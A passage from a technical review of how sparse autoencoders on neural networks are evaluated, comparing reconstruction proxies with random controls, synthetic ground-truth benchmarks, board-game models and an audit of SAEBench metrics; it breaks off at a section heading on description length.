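The best SAE on the random network reconstructed its activations more accurately than any SAE on DINOv3 did. But when Wesp and colleagues used the latents to classify anatomy, those from the random network reached an AUC of only 0.606 to 0.651, where guessing gives 0.5. They concluded that reconstruction is an insufficient proxy for whether a code contains useful meaning. Better reconstruction also didn't mean better classification between the two trained models, as DINOv3 had the lower explained variance but classified anatomy better.

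The monosemanticity score separates the trained models from the random control less clearly. A latent's score is the overlap among the organs visible in the ten images that activate it most strongly, multiplied by how concentrated those images are on a few organs. Wesp and colleagues averaged the scores of each SAE's ten best latents. All the SAEs on DINOv3 scored above those on the random network, but some on BiomedParse scored no better than the random network's, although the paper says that the random control falls well below both trained models.

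The classification result also doesn't isolate the quality of the SAE. Organs are probably harder to identify from a random network's activations, and an SAE can't add information that the activations lack. Although reconstruction need not depend on what the image model has learned, the gap shows that classification does.

### Why only some metrics expose a random control

Explained variance measures only how well a dictionary fits the activations it receives. Freezing the dictionary worsens this fit and lowers the score, but randomising the network may not, because the SAE is trained on the random network's activations. If those activations happen to be easy to describe with a few directions, the score is high whether or not the network has learned anything.

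A score based on labels can distinguish a random network from a trained one if the labelled property is hard to read from the input. Whether a CT slice contains a kidney depends on patterns across many pixels, and a random network does little to make those patterns easier to use. The language of a text is much easier to detect, since a few common words identify it. Heap and colleagues didn't test probing, but a random transformer would probably do well on such a task because it preserves the identity of the words. Chess is more like the kidney example. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues earlier found that SAEs on trained chess models captured meaningful properties of the game considerably better than SAEs on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't appear as sparse structure in the input, whereas many language concepts do.

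Sparse probing is also weak because it searches the whole dictionary for the best latent. Suppose that the texts with and without a concept lie six standard deviations apart along the ideal direction, enough to classify 99.9% of them correctly, and that noise is equal in every direction. A typical random direction, with a cosine of 0.02 to the ideal one, would classify about 52% correctly, but the best of 73,728 random directions, with a cosine of 0.09, would classify 61% correctly. Real activations are less uniform, so the figure could be higher or lower. Korznikov and colleagues likewise attribute part of their controls' probing accuracy to the number of latents available.

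In RAVEL, a control can also compensate for imperfect latents because the mask can combine many of them. Automated interpretability samples latents at random, so it has no comparable search. But any latent with a simple firing pattern can score well, and a random transformer yields many latents that fire on individual words.

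## Whether good reconstruction means recovery of known features

Random controls can expose a weak metric, but they can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. For that, researchers need activations whose features they already know, and they can make these themselves. They choose a set of directions, switch on a few at random, add them up, and train an SAE on many such sums. The SAE never receives the original directions, so the researchers can later check how many of them it has found. A common measure is the cosine similarity between a true feature $f_i$ and the nearest dictionary vector $d_j$:

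$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the dictionary contains the feature exactly. If the proxies work, SAEs with good reconstruction at the right L0 should have values close to 1.

### Random features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. In each sample, about 20 features were active, independently and with strengths that varied around 1. The samples contained no noise, so an SAE with the true dictionary and the right latents active would explain all of the variance. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values.

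When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary vector. TopK, by contrast, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

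An explained variance of 67% is low for data that an SAE could in principle reconstruct perfectly. But someone who trains an SAE on a language model doesn't know the best possible score, and the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B explained 70% of the variance at an L0 of 40.

The task is also hard because 3,200 directions are crowded in 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. If 20 features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature picks up interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$. By chance, this interference exceeds 1 for about 1.3% of inactive features, or roughly 40 of them. An encoder that only measured the activation along each true feature would therefore find about 40 absent features that looked stronger than a typical present one. It is allowed to choose only 20 features.

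### Why SAEs find the common features first

If an SAE misses a feature completely, its expected squared error rises by roughly

$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2],$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature is active and $c_i$ is its strength when active. In the version with unequal rates, missing the most common feature costs about 20,000 times as much as missing the rarest.

Given the distribution of rates, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. The rarer half, 1,600 of the 3,200 features, accounts for only 0.7%, so an SAE could ignore all of them and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Rare features also give the SAE fewer examples to learn from.

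Korznikov and colleagues found that almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka SAEs recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

Most of TopK's reconstruction error, however, probably came from activating the wrong latents or from dictionary vectors that matched their features imperfectly, rather than from missing features. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they would account for almost 99% of the activity, yet TopK explained only 71% of the variance. Explained variance combines all these errors, so it is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

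### What the TopK exception changes

TopK's success with equally common features shows that an SAE with a one-step encoder can solve this problem, so the experiment doesn't support the general claim that SAEs fail to recover features even in a simple setting. Four architectures had about the same explained variance, but one recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. This supports the narrower claim that explained variance isn't enough to establish that an SAE has recovered the features.

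Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions. The data may also suit TopK unusually well. The number of active features has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so roughly 95% of samples have between 11 and 29, and a fixed number of latents is a reasonable approximation. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, BatchTopK used anywhere from one latent to more than 80.

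Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified setup because, on Gemma 2 2B, partly frozen TopK SAEs stayed competitive with a fully trained one, as with the other architectures. But this doesn't show that TopK fails to recover Gemma's features, since the comparison relies on metrics that, by their own argument, can't establish whether an SAE has learned meaningful features.

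### A larger and more structured test

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark on which matching pursuit combined the best reconstruction with poor features, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed it to include the correlations and hierarchies that cause trouble for SAEs in language models. It generates each sample like this:

1. Draw a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. Each threshold gives its feature a chosen firing rate. These rates follow a Zipfian distribution, so a few features are common and most are rare.
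2. Switch off every feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, keep one of them at random.
3. Give each active feature a random strength, and make a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Add up the active features and a constant vector.

The hierarchy has 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features, and the remaining features have no parents or children. On average, 34 features are active per sample. The features are also less crowded than in Korznikov and colleagues' data. A typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

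They score each SAE in two ways. The first is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which, despite its name, is an average cosine similarity. It pairs dictionary vectors with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\langle d_j, f_i\rangle|,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and all vectors have length 1. The pairing matters when a latent mixes features. Suppose one dictionary vector lies halfway between two perpendicular features and another is perpendicular to both. Each feature has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest vector, so the average recovery is 0.71. The MCC is only 0.35, because the mixed vector can count for only one of the features.

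The other score is firing F1, which treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best. If a latent fires on 100 samples, the feature is present in 120, and both happen in 80, precision is 80/100, recall is 80/120 and F1 is 0.73. An SAE can have the right directions and still score poorly because its encoder activates the latents at the wrong times.

### Reconstruction compared with the truth scores

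Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they assumed the same is true of SAEs for language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were similar in both reconstruction and feature quality. Ranking the architectures by explained variance would therefore have identified neither the best nor the worst by MCC and F1.

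Even the Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore available to a linear classifier, and the SAEs failed to extract all of it. (The gap may overstate the fault in the latents, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.)

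The two ground-truth scores, MCC and F1, can also diverge at high L0. As L0 rose, the latents detected more of the cases where their features were present but also produced more false alarms. Chanin later found that MCC stays high at a high L0, while F1 falls for most architectures once L0 passes an optimum. A dictionary's directions can therefore be good even when L0 is high enough that its latents fire too often. Explained variance doesn't penalise these false alarms if the extra activations improve reconstruction.

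Changing the data can also move reconstruction and feature quality in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made features more strongly correlated, explained variance rose for every architecture except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly. They attribute the Matryoshka exception to dead latents. This pattern fits the earlier results on mixing, but the effect on MCC was inconsistent, so the evidence for mixing is weaker here than in the smaller experiments.

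Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four architectures on the same benchmark and got a very different ranking. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between true and learned features, without the one-to-one pairing:

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
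| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present this as confirmation that an SAE can have high explained variance and low recovery. BatchTopK at an L0 of 20 is an example: it explained 80% of the variance but had a recovery of 0.32, when random directions would score about 0.15. But explained variance ranks the eight SAEs in almost the same order as recovery does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The only difference is in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK at an L0 of 100, which are nearly tied on both scores. A researcher who chose among these SAEs by explained variance would have picked the one with the best recovery.

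Matryoshka is last in this table but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, possibly because of differences in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents almost stopped firing at low L0, and they changed an extra term in the loss to reduce the problem. Korznikov and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from their smaller experiment. A training problem could explain Matryoshka's poor result at an L0 of 20, but less convincingly at 100. The two studies also measure recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK.

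Until someone resolves this conflict, SynthSAEBench doesn't support a single answer about how reconstruction relates to recovery across architectures. The relationship was almost perfect among four architectures with one-step encoders, trained with one team's settings. It didn't hold in a set that included matching pursuit and a Matryoshka SAE trained to avoid dead latents.

### Chess and Othello

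Board games let researchers test SAEs on a real trained network for which many relevant concepts are known in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models receive only a list of moves, but linear probes can read the position of almost every piece from their activations, so the models seem to represent the board.

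Each concept is a yes-or-no property such as "there is a white knight on f3". With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 such properties in chess. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and defined two scores:

- Coverage: for each property, find the latent that detects it best, as measured by F1, and average these F1 scores over all properties.
- Board reconstruction: use 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. Then, in 1,000 other games, predict that a property is present whenever one of its latents fires, and compute the F1 of the predicted board.

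These are the best scores for piece positions:

| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(An appendix to the same paper lists lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for board reconstruction, but the order of the methods is the same.)

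Board reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents fire on combinations of pieces. For example, one latent might fire only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. When it fires, both pieces are there, which helps reconstruct the board. But it misses every position with only one of the pieces, so its coverage score for each piece is low. The low coverage might mean that the SAE has merged two of the model's features, as happens in absorption and mixing. It might also mean that the model itself represents common combinations, in which case the error is in the researchers' list of concepts rather than in the SAE.

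The results give the proxies some support. Both scores were highest near the bend of the sparsity–fidelity frontier, where SAEs reconstruct well with few active latents. Karvonen and colleagues also found the latents there easiest to interpret when inspecting them by hand. This supports the common practice of choosing SAEs from that region, at least when the frontier has a visible bend, which Cunningham and colleagues did not find in theirs.

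The proxies were less useful for comparing SAEs within this region. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents had about the same L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. In chess, Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than standard SAEs trained with p-annealing, but the two had comparable coverage. The evidence for all these patterns comes from plots, and Karvonen and colleagues don't report a correlation between the proxies and their scores.

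Known concepts aren't always a good test. Karvonen and colleagues scored chess SAEs on more strategic properties, and some of these were easy to detect without any knowledge of the board. The best coverage for whether the player to move still has a queen was 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one. Such properties correlate with the move number or with particular symbols in the list of moves. Check is a much better test, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The researchers had to leave out pieces on their starting squares for a similar reason. When they included these pieces, the board reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer contains little information about the board.

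### Whether artificial data are a fair test

One objection to the artificial experiments is that they assume what they need to show. Both generators build activations by adding up a few fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. A language model might instead represent some properties as curves or regions, and nobody knows how many features it has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge all of this and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

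They reply that artificial data are a best case. If an SAE can't recover features when the linear picture is true by construction, there is little reason to expect it to succeed when the picture may be false. This is a good reply if the question is whether reconstruction guarantees recovery, since one clear counterexample in a favourable setting is enough to refute the guarantee.

But the data are favourable only in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would be harder than theirs, because their features fire independently. Yet their features are far more crowded than those in SynthSAEBench, which makes it harder to tell which ones are active. A language model's features could be strongly correlated but less crowded, and it isn't clear which difference matters more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also go too far when they conclude that the problem lies in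 SAE architectures and training rather than in the assumption that models represent features linearly. Their experiment shows that SAEs have problems even if that assumption is right, but it could also be wrong.

The reply is also weaker as a defence of rankings. TopK may do well with independent features because the number of active features varies little, and Matryoshka SAEs may do well on SynthSAEBench because they are designed for hierarchies and most of the benchmark's features belong to a hierarchy. Such a ranking carries over to language models only if the generator has about the right amount of each kind of structure. SynthSAEBench provides some evidence that its generator does, since it reproduces several results from language models, including the finding that Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite mediocre reconstruction. The board-game models avoid the problem because their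 activations come from trained networks. In those models, the frontier indicated a good range of L0 but did not reflect the benefit of a wider dictionary.

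## How reliable the replacement metrics are

When reconstruction and benchmark scores disagree about an SAE, the benchmark may be wrong. A score can be too noisy to rank SAEs, or it can measure something other than feature quality. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, checked six of its metrics for both problems: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that the other metrics are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than people assume.

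SAEBench has two versions of probing. The default uses five datasets. The other, sae-probes, was added to the suite after publication and uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. It also penalises large weights in the classifier and chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out parts of the training data.

### Scoring one SAE five times

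Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on the same public Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, so any spread in the scores was noise from the metric. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For SCR and TPP, the number in the table is how many latents the edit sets to zero.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Minimum reliable difference |
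|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Default probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

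The last column is the gap that two SAEs need before a researcher who has scored each of them once can call the difference significant at the 5% level. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. Since five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of the standard deviation, Chanin uses a cut-off of 2.78 from the t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96:

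$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For example, a narrower Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents, averaged 0.756 on default one-latent probing, compared with 0.722 for the wider one. If these scores had come from single runs, the gap of 0.034 would fall just short of the required 0.035. Averaging five runs per SAE lowers the requirement to about $1.5\,s$, or 0.013, so the gap counts as real. (The audit gives $1.0\,s$ for five runs and $1.6\,s$ for three, but its formula gives about 1.5 and 2.3.) On sae-probes, however, both SAEs scored 0.763. The narrower SAE's advantage may therefore depend on which datasets the default version uses, and repeated runs can't correct for that.

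The number of datasets probably explains most of the difference in noise between the two versions. Averaging over 113 independent datasets instead of five would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$. The actual factor was about 4 on the narrower SAE and 9 on the wider one.

RAVEL's score has low noise partly because the variations in its two components, cause and isolation, cancel out. The components had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it was only 0.001. Runs that changed more of the intended attributes evidently also disturbed the others more, by almost the same amount. Comparisons based on only one component are therefore much noisier than comparisons based on the RAVEL score.

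The coefficient of variation can also mislead, because it compares the noise with the average score and not with the differences between SAEs. TPP with 50 latents and SCR with 500 have nearly the same standard deviation, but TPP looks almost four times as noisy because its scores are closer to zero. Probing looks especially precise because guessing alone gives an accuracy of about 0.5. When Chanin gave an SAE random weights and tuned its threshold to keep L0 the same, it still scored 0.745 on sae-probes with five latents, compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE. The noise should therefore be compared with the 0.136 gap between these scores instead of the full 0.881.

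### Scores during training

Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each at an L0 of 50 and of 100, for 1.5 billion tokens to see whether the metrics improve as an SAE learns. Reconstruction, both versions of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved steadily. TPP fell whenever the edit removed 50 or more latents but rose when it removed 10 or fewer. SCR fell for all four SAEs when the edit removed 500 latents. When it removed 10, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens.

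Chanin treats a falling score as a clear warning sign because it implies that training makes the SAE worse, but training might do so in some respects. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training time, so an SAE could reconstruct better while separating concepts less well, and a good measure of disentanglement would then fall. The SCR results with 10 latents fit this explanation, since the score fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, whose design resists absorption. Absorption is a less natural explanation for the decline with 500 latents, because an edit that large should usually include the latents that have absorbed the concept.

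It would also be wrong to conclude that SCR prefers untrained SAEs in general. With 10 latents, the SAE with random weights scored −0.002 and the trained one 0.208. (These scores come from a reduced version of the test, so they don't match the table.)

The same checkpoints show how well each metric separates the four SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by how much a single SAE's score fluctuated between consecutive checkpoints, after removing any smooth trend. This ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for default one-latent probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR's ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 when the edit removed 20 latents or fewer, which is higher than RAVEL's, so noise isn't SCR's main problem. TPP's ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 depending on the number of latents.

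Squared error separated the SAEs more clearly than any other metric did. But differences in squared error were easy to detect here, because two of the SAEs could use twice as many latents as the other two, which directly improves reconstruction.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers more often compare close variants of one design. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries the training drew at random at each step, from one to four, in addition to the full dictionary. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds, and each run provided nine usable checkpoints. The audit divides the variance of every metric into a part due to the variant, a part due to the training seed and a part due to the checkpoint:

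$$\text{variant share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL. The audit calls the first four reconstruction metrics, though the share of latents that ever fire isn't really one, and mean squared error and explained variance carry almost the same information. Two measures of how much the reconstruction damages the model's predictions had shares of only 0.16 and 0.12.

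The list of seven is less certain than the simulation suggests, because the simulation treats all scores as independent, although the nine checkpoints from a training run share a seed. If the variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would still differ by chance, with a variance of about a third of the seed variance. For RAVEL, the seed share was 0.26, so chance would produce a variant share of about 0.09. The actual variant share of 0.25 is 2.9 times as large, but a standard F-test requires a ratio of about 4.1 for significance. The ratio is about 9 for the divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, so this prediction measure separates the variants more clearly than RAVEL does, despite its lower variant share.

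The rankings from different seeds support this correction. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.87 for the divergence and 0.20 for RAVEL. Sae-probes with one or five latents passes the stricter test, with ratios of about 10 and 8. Default one-latent probing fails it by a wide margin, and a different variant ranked best in each of its three seeds.

Different metrics also disagreed about which Matryoshka variant was best. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs with different architectures and L0 values. Each ranking covers only four SAEs, so two metrics can easily disagree by chance, and noise lowers agreement even between metrics that measure the same thing. The 0.08 correlation therefore shows that these metrics can't reliably rank similar SAEs, but not that they measure different properties.

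Noise also limits how strongly the proxies can correlate with the benchmark scores. If true quality accounts for a share $r$ of the variance in a benchmark score, even a proxy that tracked quality perfectly would correlate with that score at only $\sqrt{r}$. The variant share was 0.05 for default one-latent probing and 0.27 for sae-probes with one latent, which would limit the correlations to about 0.22 and 0.52, respectively. These shares are rough estimates, but they mean that a study of similar SAEs could find almost no link between reconstruction and probing even if the true link were strong.

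### Comparison with known features

A noise-free metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five architectures at seven L0 values each) on the artificial data from SynthSAEBench and compared their benchmark scores with their MCC, the matched cosine similarity between dictionary vectors and true features. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that it learned roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 features and counted only those as "in the dictionary".

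Some tasks were about a single feature and others about a combination, because a human concept may not match a single feature of the model. For example, a model might represent "is the letter L" with one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. Tasks on features outside the dictionary served as a control, since a good metric shouldn't reward an SAE for them. The table gives rank correlations with MCC at 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and at 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

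| Task | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single feature in the dictionary | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combination in the dictionary | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing, combination partly outside | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Probing, single feature outside | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, features in the dictionary | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
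| SCR, features in the dictionary | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Of the replacement metrics, probing tracked MCC best. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was 0.49 to 0.87 on features in the dictionary and on mixed combinations, but only weak on features outside it. On single features, probing hardly separated the better SAEs from the rest, since almost every trained SAE reached more than 99% accuracy while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

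Probing accuracy also failed to track the other ground-truth measure, the F1 score for whether latents fire on the right samples. The correlation was −0.22 for single features and 16 latents. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires on the wrong samples doesn't necessarily lower the probe's accuracy. A metric passes the audit if it tracks either measure. That is reasonable for a general check, but someone who wants to use a latent directly as a detector needs a metric that tracks F1.

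Part of probing's correlation with MCC may also come from L0. The 35 SAEs had L0 values from 15 to 45, and MCC tended to rise or stay level as L0 increased. If probing accuracy also rises with L0, it will correlate with MCC even if probing can't identify the better of two SAEs at the same L0. The artificial tasks also imitate sparse probing in general, so they show that the idea behind both sae-probes and the default version is sound, but not that sae-probes is more valid.

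TPP with 10 latents had no correlation with MCC, and at every setting it tracked features outside the dictionary better than those inside. Chanin suspects it responds to some kind of mixing between the two groups. But on three altered versions of the artificial data, TPP with 10 latents correlated with MCC at 0.65 to 0.77. Each of these correlations was calculated from only nine SAEs, including a perfect one and three deliberately broken ones, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

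With 10 latents, SCR's correlation was 0.65, similar to probing's. But Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR at this setting. SCR apparently separates poor SAEs from decent ones but can't identify the best. With 500 latents the correlation was strongly negative, so better SAEs tended to score worse. This supports the audit's reading of the decline during training, at least when the edit removes many latents.

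Chanin adds that the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the altered versions of the data. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so few that chance alone produces large swings. The result for the perfect SAE is better evidence against SCR.

### Why a precise metric can measure the wrong thing

Squared error is precise for reasons unrelated to feature quality. It averages over many tokens, needs no classifier or judge, and is the quantity that training directly reduces. In the comparison of Matryoshka variants, the squared-error ranking was the same for all three seeds, from one nested dictionary (best) to four (worst). This order is expected if each additional dictionary diverts some of the training from the full reconstruction. Squared error therefore accurately measures how much nesting worsens reconstruction, but not any benefit of nesting.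 Sae-probes with five latents also gave a consistent result across seeds, but the best variant on that metric had two nested dictionaries.

A metric can be precise and still misleading. Matching pursuit SAEs have excellent reconstruction but poor features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five copies of each SAE at each L0, and for most architectures the copies scored so similarly that the spread isn't visible on their plots. More training runs would only have made a researcher who chose matching pursuit for its reconstruction more confident in the wrong choice.

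Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short proof that reconstruction alone can't identify the right latents. It covers linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity rule. If the columns of the decoder $W$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the reconstruction of $x$ is $WW^\top x$. Now rotate the latents with a matrix $Q$, so that the decoder becomes $W' = WQ$. Then

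$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

and the reconstruction is the same for every input. But the latents have changed from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. With two latents and a rotation of 45°, a concept that one latent carried alone is now split equally between both. A linear classifier that uses all the latents loses nothing, but a classifier restricted to one latent may do worse.

In an SAE, such a rotation would usually make more latents active, which would raise L0. So the proof shows why researchers need a sparsity measure as well as reconstruction. It doesn't explain why reconstruction at a fixed L0 can still be misleading, which happens because of faults such as absorption and mixing that don't raise L0.

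Gupte and colleagues also observed this kind of change. They trained the small model Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations and fine-tuned an SAE on each new version. Fine-tuning brought reconstruction most of the way back to the level of a control model trained on real text. Probes using all the latents did about as well as the control, but probes using only a few stayed worse, so the information was still there but spread across more latents. The effect wasn't robust on Gemma 2 2B, and each model had only one training run per condition, so the result is only suggestive.

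### Which claims of decoupling still stand

The audit weakens any claim that reconstruction and feature quality diverge if that claim rests on SCR or TPP. This affects two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs lead in SAEBench, and the finding that wider dictionaries make concepts harder to edit separately. The audit also weakens some evidence in favor of the proxies, because ReLU SAEs' poor SCR and TPP scores were part of the evidence that SAEs with a worse sparsity-reconstruction frontier also have worse latents.

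Noise alone can't explain the Matryoshka lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents in their main results. At that setting, the wider Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, more than twice the minimum reliable difference. SCR with 20 latents still correlated positively with MCC in a smaller set of 15 SAEs. The lead probably reflects a real difference in SCR, but it is poor evidence that Matryoshka's features are better, because SCR ranks a perfect dictionary below 11 imperfect ones.

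Claims that rest on absorption remain untested. Chanin left that metric out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault and doesn't score overall quality, so the audit has no noise estimate for it and no comparison with ground truth. The absorption gap that Bussmann and colleagues found between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is far larger than the noise in any metric in the audit, but the poor results for SCR and TPP are not evidence that absorption is valid. These problems don't affect the evidence from matching pursuit, which uses known features and no SAEBench score.

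Dropping SCR and TPP would also leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that tests the dictionary vectors, and RAVEL had no clear signal on the Matryoshka variants. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's dictionary vectors among its latents, which makes them useless for reconstruction or steering. The scores for default probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability didn't change, because these metrics use only the activations. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP fell too, but its original score was already within the noise.

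The most reliable metric, sae-probes, also has a limit that the artificial data couldn't test. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader argued that even an ideal SAE might do badly on its probing tasks, because the model may not represent a concept like logical entailment as a direction at the chosen layer, or the concept may consist of more features than the probe can use. This mainly affects comparisons between SAEs and other methods, but a task that an ideal SAE would fail may also score a worse SAE above a better one.

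The audit's evidence is limited. The training tests use one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a single run for each of the four SAEs that differ in architecture or L0. The comparison with ground truth uses a benchmark that Chanin helped create, in which every feature is a single direction. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so the audit doesn't compare them with ground truth.

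As of October 2026, SAEBench's other authors appear to have published no reply, and some researchers still use the two rejected metrics, SCR and TPP. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) treats a higher TPP score as meaning a better SAE. Gupte and colleagues used both metrics to measure the damage from training on generated text. On Gemma, their TPP results changed sign across layers and generations with no clear pattern, as expected from such a noisy metric.

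## Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing a dictionary

Probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability need labelled concepts or a language model as judge. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed a criterion that needs neither. Among SAEs that reconstruct accurately enough, it selects the one with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the SAE's latent activations. Description length depends on width as well as L0, because it takes more bits to specify which latents are active when there are more to choose from. The criterion can therefore reject some very wide and very sparse dictionaries that look good on the sparsity–fidelity frontier. Whether it also picks the dictionary with the right features depends on how one counts the bits.

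### Two-part codes

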